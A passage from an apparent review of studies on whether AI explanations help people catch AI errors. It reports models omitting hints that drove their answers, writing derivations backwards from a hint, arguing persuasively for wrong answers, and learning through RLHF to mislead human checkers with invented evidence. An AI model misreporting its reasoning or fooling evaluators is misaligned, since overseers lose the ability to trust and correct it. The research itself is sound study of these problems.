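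Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The difference in effect between right and wrong answers was statistically significant, and Kim and colleagues report no such difference for explanations. The sources in the study were real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of links from a chatbot.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, people ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had opened a source and 24.2% if they had not. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not explain the whole difference.

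Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers again, from 68.2% to 76.9%. This doesn't mean designers should leave explanations out, because people who saw only sources also rejected more right answers, which matters more when the AI is seldom wrong. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have answered about 74% of the questions correctly with explanations and sources, and 69% with sources alone.

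Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one of Theta's, more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the same explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so those three answers may have been easier to doubt for other reasons.

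On average, participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted them. This is worrying in itself, because a reader needs no knowledge of geography to see that 213 is about half of 430, and some participants did see it.

### How to separate discrimination from acceptance bias

An explanation that raises agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by 5 may have made people more willing to accept answers, better at judging them, or both. Psychologists separate these effects with two formulas from signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying how people tell a signal from noise. Let *H* be the share of right answers that people accept and *F* the share of wrong answers that they accept. Discrimination is then

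*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

and acceptance bias is

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a share to a normal score, which is a position on the bell curve measured in standard deviations. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

The formulas are based on a model in which each answer strikes the reader as more or less convincing, and the reader accepts every answer that is convincing enough to pass a threshold. Right answers are more convincing on average, but some wrong answers are more convincing than some right ones. *d′* is the difference between how convincing right and wrong answers are on average, in standard deviations, so a reader who can't tell them apart has a *d′* of 0. *c* is the position of the threshold. A *c* of 0 means that the reader has no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers, and a negative *c* means that they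 accept answers readily.

In the hypothetical example, the reader's acceptance rate rose from 60% to 80% for right answers and from 30% to 50% for wrong ones. The reader's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (*d′*) barely changes, from 0.78 to 0.84, while *c* falls from 0.14 to −0.42, meaning the reader is more inclined to accept answers whether they are right or wrong.

For Kim and colleagues' questions, the formulas give a *d′* of −0.33 when people saw only the answer. It is negative because people found wrong answers more convincing than right ones. It was −0.17 with an explanation, 0.15 with sources, and 0.10 with both. Explanations may have improved discrimination slightly, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance. It is clearer that explanations made people more inclined to accept answers, right or wrong, as *c* fell from −0.61 to −0.86.

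### Five ways of presenting the same answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for answers that people could hardly check. The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants had finished secondary school, so they knew the basic ideas but mostly could not have solved the problems. Each participant judged whether eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, were correct. Four of the eight were, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

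The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw DeepSeek R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace by another model. A fourth saw a one-sided justification by another model, which the researchers had told to explain why the given answer was correct, whether or not it was. The fifth group saw arguments both for and against the answer.

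In the paper's example of two-sided arguments, the AI has solved an integral correctly. The argument for the answer goes through the derivation. The argument against it lists mistakes that someone could make, such as forgetting a factor of ½, but does not identify any in the solution. An argument against an answer is therefore not always evidence that the answer is wrong, though it does give the reader specific mistakes to check for.

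Palod and colleagues report how many right and wrong answers each group accepted. The values of *d′* and *c* below are calculated from those figures and do not appear in their paper.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* | *c* | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 47.3% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 43.9% |
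| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 41.9% |
| Two-sided arguments | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 40.9% |

People who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Those who saw a one-sided justification or a full trace accepted answers more readily (lower *c*), but all four groups that saw an explanation were better than the answer-only group at telling right answers from wrong ones (higher *d′*). The full trace led to a slightly higher *d′* than the two-sided arguments, and the one-sided justification to one that was not much lower.

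Palod and colleagues read their results differently. They call traces and one-sided justifications "persuasive but not informative", and conclude that only two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. They also write that traces and one-sided justifications increased false trust, meaning the share of accepted answers that were wrong, compared with the answer alone. But that share was 47.3% in the answer-only group and lower in every group that saw an explanation.

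In a footnote, they acknowledge the answer-only figure and say that people knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones when they saw only an answer. That is probably true, but it supports the opposite conclusion, because if people with the same limited knowledge do better with an explanation, they have learned something from it.

The worry about one-sided justifications still has a basis. The group that saw them accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, the most of any group, and someone whose job is to stop errors may care more about that than about *d′*. The two-sided group accepted the fewest wrong answers, at 46.9%. It accepted the same share of all answers as the answer-only group, 57.3%, so its better results did not come from accepting more or fewer answers overall. Showing the full trace barely changed acceptance of wrong answers and raised acceptance of right ones by about 15 points.

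These results come from small groups. With 25 people judging eight answers each, every percentage in the two acceptance columns is based on 100 judgements or slightly fewer. The full trace improved *d′* by about 0.4 compared with the answer alone. Treating every judgement as independent gives a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.1 to 0.9 for that improvement, so the trace may have helped a great deal or not at all. The one-sided justification produced a smaller improvement, with weaker evidence.

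The statistical tests that Palod and colleagues report do not resolve this, because they compare each group only with the two-sided group. In a regression that allows for differences between people and between problems, people who saw only the answer judged significantly fewer answers correctly than those who saw two-sided arguments, and people who saw one-sided justifications accepted significantly more wrong answers. In a simpler comparison of percentages, either difference could be due to chance. Palod and colleagues report no test of the full trace against the bare answer, but the trace group judged 60.5% of the answers correctly, almost the same as the two-sided group's 60.4%. If the regression is evidence that two-sided arguments help, a similar test would probably have favoured the full trace over the bare answer too.

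### Explanations that feel helpful

After each problem, the four groups that saw an explanation also said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided justifications, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the full traces. This is nearly the reverse of the order one might expect, since DeepSeek R1 produced the trace on its way to the answer, even if the trace was not fully faithful. A different model wrote the one-sided justification afterwards, on instructions to defend whatever answer it received.

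People were also more likely to accept an answer when they found its trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of these answers, compared with 35.6% when they found the trace unhelpful. But their judgements were less accurate when they found the trace helpful (55.8% correct) than when they found it unhelpful (66.7%). These figures support the assumption that people accept answers they feel they understand. However, people judged the answer before they rated the explanation, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

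If disliking a trace did lead people to reject its answer, they were often right to do so, because most of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful were wrong. A full trace may contain repeated attempts and changes of mind that alert a reader to a possible error, and a summary or a justification written afterwards may leave these out. The *d′* values are consistent with this, but the differences between the explanation groups are even less certain than their difference from the answer-only group.

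Knowing the subject also made a difference, although splitting 25 people's results by familiarity leaves very small samples. When people said they could not solve a problem, they correctly judged 46.7% of the answers with no explanation, 51.2% with a one-sided justification and 58.9% with a full trace. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they were right 80.0% of the time with no explanation and 61.5% with two-sided arguments. The arguments against an answer may have led some of these people to misjudge answers they would otherwise have judged correctly, or the difference may be chance.

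### Other experiments on discrimination

People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones in a study that asked how confident they were in an AI's answers instead of whether they accepted them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from three language models with the explanations that the models give by default. They measured discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. People scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' own confidence in the same answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had information about their likely errors that readers did not get from the explanations. This comparison is between people and models, so it can't show whether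 people would have done better or worse without an explanation.

Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the answer was no more likely to be correct. Readers seem to take length as a sign of quality. Similarly, people found longer explanations of psychological findings more satisfying.

Two further experiments included a group that saw only the AI's answer. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict, from a short table of facts, whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

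People followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only its prediction, but they were no more accurate. The researchers had predicted that the most persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI most and would harm accuracy most, but that did not happen. People followed the AI somewhat less often with extremely persuasive explanations than with neutral ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off.

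Marusich and colleagues analyzed right and wrong predictions separately and found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. People who saw only the prediction seemed better at telling the two apart. Palod and colleagues' figures point the other way. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is a reason for doubt rather than firm evidence that explanations make people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

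The kind of task may account for some of the disagreement. A wrong answer to a physics problem has to come from a mistake, and an explanation may reveal it. But a prediction that a student will pass a course can be wrong even when the reasoning behind it is sound, because students with good habits and educated parents sometimes fail. In that case, a reader who studied the explanation carefully would find no error.

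Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4's verdicts were right 80% of the time. Participants judged some cases with no AI, some with its verdict alone, and some with a written reason, highlighted words or both. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants on average made the same mistake in about 53% of cases without seeing its verdict, about 71% with the verdict alone, and about 77% with a written reason.

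Written reasons significantly increased overreliance and also made people reject fewer right verdicts. Neither written reasons nor highlighting significantly affected overall accuracy, and highlighting did not significantly affect overreliance either. Seeing a wrong verdict raised the error rate by about 18 percentage points, and the written reason added roughly 6 more, so removing the explanation would have prevented only part of this increase.

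### More acceptance, but perhaps better discrimination too

There is fairly strong evidence that written explanations make people more willing to accept AI answers. Bansal and colleagues found this with highlighted words and short arguments, Kim and colleagues with ChatGPT's paragraphs, Marusich and colleagues with neutral explanations of predictions, and Chen, Li and colleagues with written reasons for a verdict. The experiments used different models and tasks, and in each, people accepted more wrong answers as well as more right ones. There are exceptions, such as Bansal and colleagues' book reviews and the two-sided arguments, so the effect depends on the explanation and the task.

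The claim that explanations don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones is much weaker. Bansal and colleagues found no overall gain in accuracy, but they compared explanations with a confidence figure, which already helps people decide when to trust the AI. People's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved slightly if at all in Kim and colleagues' results, improved more in Palod and colleagues', and seems to have got worse in Marusich and colleagues'. When estimates vary this much and most are imprecise, not finding a significant gain doesn't show that there is none.

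A larger version of Palod and colleagues' experiment could settle the question for their kind of problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.3 in *d′*, with four right and four wrong answers per person, researchers would need about 150 people in each group rather than the original 25. They would need more if some people are generally much more willing than others to accept answers. They should also compare every kind of explanation with the answer alone, since most people who worry that explanations mislead have that comparison in mind.

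Even with the gain in Palod and colleagues' figures, these readers would not be good reviewers. The people who saw a full reasoning trace had the highest discrimination (*d′* = 0.57) and still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. They could have accepted fewer by being stricter, but at that level of discrimination, accepting only 10% of wrong answers would mean rejecting about three quarters of the right ones.

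## Does a convincing explanation show that the answer is right?

Readers who accept half of the wrong answers they see may be using the explanations badly, or the explanations may do little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation is evidence for an answer only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations. If an AI system can argue equally well for any answer, a good argument from it is not evidence that the answer is right.

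Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio. In this case, the ratio is the share of right answers that come with a convincing explanation, divided by the share of wrong answers that do. It tells a reader how far to revise the odds that an answer is right:

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong).

Suppose 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones come with a convincing explanation. A reader who starts with even odds that an answer is right, then sees a convincing explanation, ends up at odds of 9 to 8 (0.9/0.8), so the probability rises from 50% to about 53%. If only 10% of wrong answers came with a convincing explanation, the same reader would end up at 9 to 1, or 90%.

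In the first case, an unconvincing explanation is stronger evidence about the answer than a convincing one. The AI gives unconvincing explanations for 10% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so seeing one halves the odds that the answer is right. But for a reader who knows that the AI is right 90% of the time, those odds only fall from 9 to 1 to 4.5 to 1, which still favours the answer.

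The marked routes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes were about as good as evidence can get, because a wrong answer never came with a route that avoided the walls. The justifications in Palod and colleagues' experiment were much weaker evidence. If we count accepting an answer as finding its justification convincing, the group that read one-sided justifications had a ratio of 74 to 58, or about 1.3.

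How strongly a convincing explanation supports an answer also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) points out that technical vocabulary in a medical explanation may convince a layperson, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Fewer wrong answers come with explanations that convince a doctor, so a doctor who finds an explanation convincing has better evidence that the answer is right than a layperson does.

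### How well models argue for wrong answers

In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) took 500 commonsense questions and told three language models to convince an audience that a wrong option was "definitely correct". Online workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was as 1, 3 or 5, first without the explanation and then with it. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

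GPT-4's larger gain doesn't show that its explanations were the most convincing. The wrong answers seem to have been the same for all three models, so the ratings without explanations should have been similar. Instead, GPT-4's raters started much lower than the others and still finished lowest. Some of the answers were barely wrong, because the researchers chose the second-best option for each question. For example, "trouble" counted as a wrong answer to a question about what the government sometimes has too much of. The experiment also can't give a likelihood ratio, because nobody rated explanations of right answers.

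In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested right answers as well as wrong ones. They took 50 questions about social situations and 50 about general knowledge of everyday life, each with one right and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer. People then rated how plausible a single answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with 1,000 from an earlier study in which people saw no arguments.

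| What people saw with the answer | Social: right answers | Social: wrong answers | General: right answers | General: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| Argument for | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Argument against | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

Arguments for an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible and right answers less plausible. The gap in ratings between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.77 points to 1.03 on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the general ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, readers infer that it is only plausible. The ratings without arguments came from different people, which may account for part of the change.

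People still rated right answers about a point higher on average than wrong ones when each came with an argument from GPT-4o. But they had judged these answers well without help, and the arguments made their judgement worse.

Showing both arguments also left a smaller gap than showing neither. This seems to conflict with Palod and colleagues' results, where two-sided arguments appeared to help. However, their participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones unaided. Seeing arguments for both sides may help people who have little other basis for judging an answer, but may distract those who already know it.

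In both experiments, the researchers selected wrong answers and told the model to defend them. In ordinary use, a model mostly defends answers it produced itself. Its mistakes may then be subtler, since the model didn't detect them, or its arguments may be weaker, since nobody told it to be persuasive. Either difference would change the likelihood ratio.

### Bad reasons and unfaithful accounts

An explanation can fail because its reasons don't support the answer, or because it is unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it seems convincing or fits the way people reason. A plausible explanation can still give bad reasons or be unfaithful.

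*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a model gave a valid justification for its answer but misdescribed how it had reached it. (A chain of thought is roughly the same as a reasoning trace.) Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near these two. When asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method shows that the sum is 95, so the explanation would help a pupil learning arithmetic, but it would mislead an engineer who wanted to know how the model adds.

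A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong answer. A right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm has a third side of 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm. If a model simply adds 5 and 12 to get a third side of 17 cm, reports exactly that, and gives the perimeter as 34 cm, its explanation is completely faithful. Barez and colleagues don't treat correct reasoning as a strict requirement for faithfulness, because a model can reason badly.

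A faithful explanation of a mistake is useful to readers who know Pythagoras' theorem, because they can see where the model went wrong. Readers who don't know it learn only how the model got 34. If a model correctly reports which source it relied on, but that source is wrong, even an expert may see nothing wrong with the explanation.

Researchers often assume, without testing it, that a model's written reasoning accurately describes how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers that used chains of thought. It classified 217 as making central claims that depended on the text reflecting the model's internal computation.

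### How often models leave out what influenced them

Researchers can test faithfulness by giving a model an irrelevant reason to choose an answer, then checking whether its explanation mentions that reason. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues did this by rearranging the options in multiple-choice questions. The model might see several solved questions whose answer was always B, then a new question in which B was wrong. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose B anyway and wrote a detailed argument for it, but never mentioned the pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, this kind of bias lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

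Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem along with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led neatly to 4. They traced its internal steps and found that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the hint.

If the hint had given a different number, the model would presumably have produced a cosine to fit it. A derivation like this is little evidence for its answer unless the reader can check the steps. A reader who calculates the cosine will find the mistake, whether or not the explanation was faithful. For other readers, it matters a lot whether the reasons led to the answer or the model wrote them to match it.

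Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and measured how often models mentioned using a hint that had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that the reasoning traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not a sign that the model has disclosed the hint.

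Young ran a similar test, with 498 questions, on DeepSeek R1 and 11 other reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. When a hint had changed their answer, the models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Because the rates differ so much, one model's rate is a poor guide to another's.

Many users read only a model's answer, so they may miss an acknowledgement that appears in its reasoning. By a keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the answers that followed them did. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but it may be missing simply because a short answer leaves out most of a long trace.

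*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports that 11 models tested in December 2025 mentioned a planted hint in only 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But these figures include trials in which the model ignored the hint, and an explanation can be faithful without mentioning a hint that had no effect on the answer.

When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as a sign that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them, but the question itself suggested that there was something to notice. In a separate test, models told to report hints reported them in 68.2% of trials that contained none, which makes the models' later answers hard to trust as well.

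The best objection to all these tests is that an explanation can leave something out without being false. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) studied cases in which three small models followed a hint but didn't mention it in their reasoning. They replaced the reasoning with three dots and let the model answer again. The answer changed more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one. In those cases the reasoning had helped produce the answer, even though it left out the hint.

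Zaman and Srivastava also had the models explain the same answers many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares marking an option. They conclude that many explanations that fail the hint test are incomplete rather than unfaithful.

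This is a fair criticism of the percentages, but it doesn't help a reader who sees only one explanation. If the professor's opinion determined the answer, the reader needs to know that more than anything else in the text. An explanation that omits it can mislead the reader about as badly as a false one, even if everything it says is true.

### What training on human approval rewards

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and further training makes the first model more likely to produce outputs that score well. This favours right answers if the raters can tell right from wrong, but otherwise a wrong answer with a persuasive argument scores as well as a right one. Training could then raise the share of wrong answers that come with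 convincing explanations, which would bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model answered questions about stories of roughly 4,000 words by choosing between two options and writing an argument for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model based on judgements of such arguments and once with a reward model based on general chatbot ratings. The other model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people checked programs in a similar way.

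People then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the text. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after training | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after training |
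|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training made the models' outputs hardly any more accurate, but people approved them more often. In the first row, their judgments became less accurate than a coin toss. They weren't putting in less effort, since the readers still used their full three minutes and the students spent slightly longer on each program.

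Training made the models' mistakes harder to spot. Before training, one argument supported option A at the start and option B at the end, and readers noticed the switch. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. One reader approved of a wrong answer because of statistics that the model had made up. The programs became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students thought to run.

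Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code. The reward models for the story task weren't given the stories, so they could score an argument only on how it sounded. The training software also cut the stories so short that, for about 86% to 88% of the questions, the model couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left, so training could improve almost nothing except its persuasiveness.

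Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the version that used general chatbot ratings. They supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign of the original problem of reward rising while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the experiment with human judges or retrain the models in the other two versions.

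They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but one of their own results doesn't fit. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy barely improved, yet the reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy. The other changes must therefore explain part of the difference. The original researchers replied that they limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators can't check everything either. That is true of many evaluators, but a story with most of its text missing is an extreme case.

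The human results still show that a model trained against a judge who can't check its answers may learn to fool people who are trying to check them, but they don't reliably indicate how much ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and add that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

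### Training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify

If training can make a model better at fooling a checker, it might also make its solutions easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with primary-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge a solution became slower and less accurate. Rewarding only right answers therefore isn't enough to produce explanations people can use.

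Their alternative repeats two steps over several rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A much larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

The verifier then trains on solutions from earlier rounds, including wrong ones it accepted, so the next round's sneaky solutions have to be more convincing. Ideally, the verifier would end up accepting every right solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every wrong one from either prover. The training is meant to raise the likelihood ratio by pushing the share of right answers that are convincing towards 100% and the share of wrong answers that are convincing towards zero.

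The helpful prover's accuracy rose from round to round. People also judged its solutions faster and more accurately, although the training had used the small verifier and no human judgements. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were right. But it was less accurate than the model trained only on right answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

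They suggest that developers might avoid this tax by letting one model solve the problem however it likes and training another to turn its working into a readable solution. The reader would get a good justification, but not necessarily a faithful account of how the first model found the answer. That is a reasonable trade-off for someone who only needs to check a maths problem.

The method has so far worked only under narrow conditions. Kirchner and colleagues tested it on one set of easy problems. Training became unstable when the verifier was far too small, and the solutions were hard for people to read when the verifier was as large as the prover. The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder for people to spot in later rounds, though this finding comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

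The method also needs problems with known answers. In another version, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was right. Against the smaller verifiers, the prover learned to write convincing wrong solutions, and its accuracy fell below 20%. Known answers prevent this in primary-school maths, but they are scarce for the hard questions where people most need help judging an AI's explanation.

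## Which explanations and tasks make errors easier to catch?

Kirchner and colleagues tried to make solutions easier to check by changing how a model writes them. Without changing the model, designers can also change what people see beside its answer or what they have to do before accepting it. If explanations help by making answers easier to check, they should help most when readers can compare them with the question.

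### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of AI support on two tasks. In one, 100 people solved visual puzzles by choosing which of eight panels completed a grid of shapes. In the other, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the law-school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten problems in each task, and people earned 10 shekels for every correct answer.

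On the puzzles, people who read a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while people who saw the probability the AI gave each option corrected 37.5%. Each group had about 20 people, and each person saw four errors, so the groups made 13 and 30 corrections respectively. The difference across all the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = .055). No kind of support made people significantly more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone did.

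The two groups also faced different errors. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a small network trained on such puzzles. Cohen and colleagues chose ten puzzles separately for each group so that each model would be wrong on four. DCNet's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot.

The law-school questions gave a clearer result, in favour of written explanations.

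| What people saw with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

(The 89.2% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.) ChatGPT-5's explanations made people more accurate both when it was right and when it was wrong, so they did more than make people agree with it more often. Of the 24-point gain in accuracy over seeing only the answer, about 16 points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more errors. Only the group that saw these explanations did better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time, but it still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

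If we treat every judgement as independent, the 20-point rise in corrected errors has a rough 95% confidence interval of 5 to 35 points. Cohen and colleagues give the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, so one of them is probably a mistake. The advantage in accuracy is large enough that a mistake there would hardly matter, but the advantage in error correction is less certain.

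In a smaller study, 27 people answered visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. The explanation was either text or a heatmap marking the parts of the image that most affected the AI's choice. Explanations raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. In 206 cases, a person's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong in these cases, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after seeing the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference of three answers. A study this small could easily miss a modest benefit.

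Cohen and colleagues changed their paper's title and claims between the first version, in April 2026, and the third, in November. In the current abstract, they conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task. In the closing section, they still warn of a "persuasion paradox", in which explanations raise confidence and reliance without improving performance and sometimes make it worse. The three-stage study fits the first part of that warning. The claim that explanations sometimes make performance worse is based on puzzle results that could be due to chance, and the law-school results go against the whole warning.

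### Does being able to check the text explain the contrast?

Explanations may have helped with the law questions because people could check them. Someone told that an answer choice assumes something the passage never states can reread the passage, whereas someone reading a puzzle explanation has to turn sentences into shapes and hold them in mind. Cohen and colleagues favour a similar account, in which verbal explanations suit a verbal task but make a visual one harder.

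But a claim such as "each row adds one circle" is easy to check by counting circles. People also did far worse with the experts' explanations than with ChatGPT-5's, though both were equally easy to compare with the passage. (Cohen and colleagues took the experts' explanations from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where they had not improved accuracy either.) So being able to check the text can't fully explain these results.

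The tasks also differed in their models and prompts. ChatGPT-5 is newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes miscounted the shapes, so the researchers had to put the counts in Claude's prompt. Claude had to defend the option it thought best, whereas ChatGPT-5 had to comment briefly on each of the four answer choices. Comments on every choice give the reader reasons to consider the alternatives, much like the two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment. This difference in prompts may have mattered more than whether the task was visual.

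The two systems' probabilities also differed in how well they indicated errors. DCNet's tended to be lower when it was wrong, so readers could treat a low probability as a warning. ChatGPT-5 usually stated a very high probability for its choice whether it was right or not, so readers could have learned little from it.

A fairer test would keep the model and the questions fixed and vary only the explanation. For example, one group could read a defense of a single choice while another reads comments on all four. Until someone runs such a test, the law-school result is good evidence that a written explanation can help people catch errors, but it provides little evidence about why.

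### Better judgement or only more caution?

Law-school questions do not guarantee a good result. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people two hard law-school questions and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice always argued for an answer, which was right half the time on the law questions. One group saw the advice unchanged. For the other groups, the researchers added a disclaimer telling people to verify the information, highlighted the words GPT-4o had generated with the least confidence, or left out the final answer so that people had to work it out from the argument.

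The table covers the law questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. *d′* measures discrimination, and *c* measures acceptance bias, with a lower value meaning readier acceptance. Both are calculated from Bo and colleagues' figures.

| Version of the advice | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
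| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

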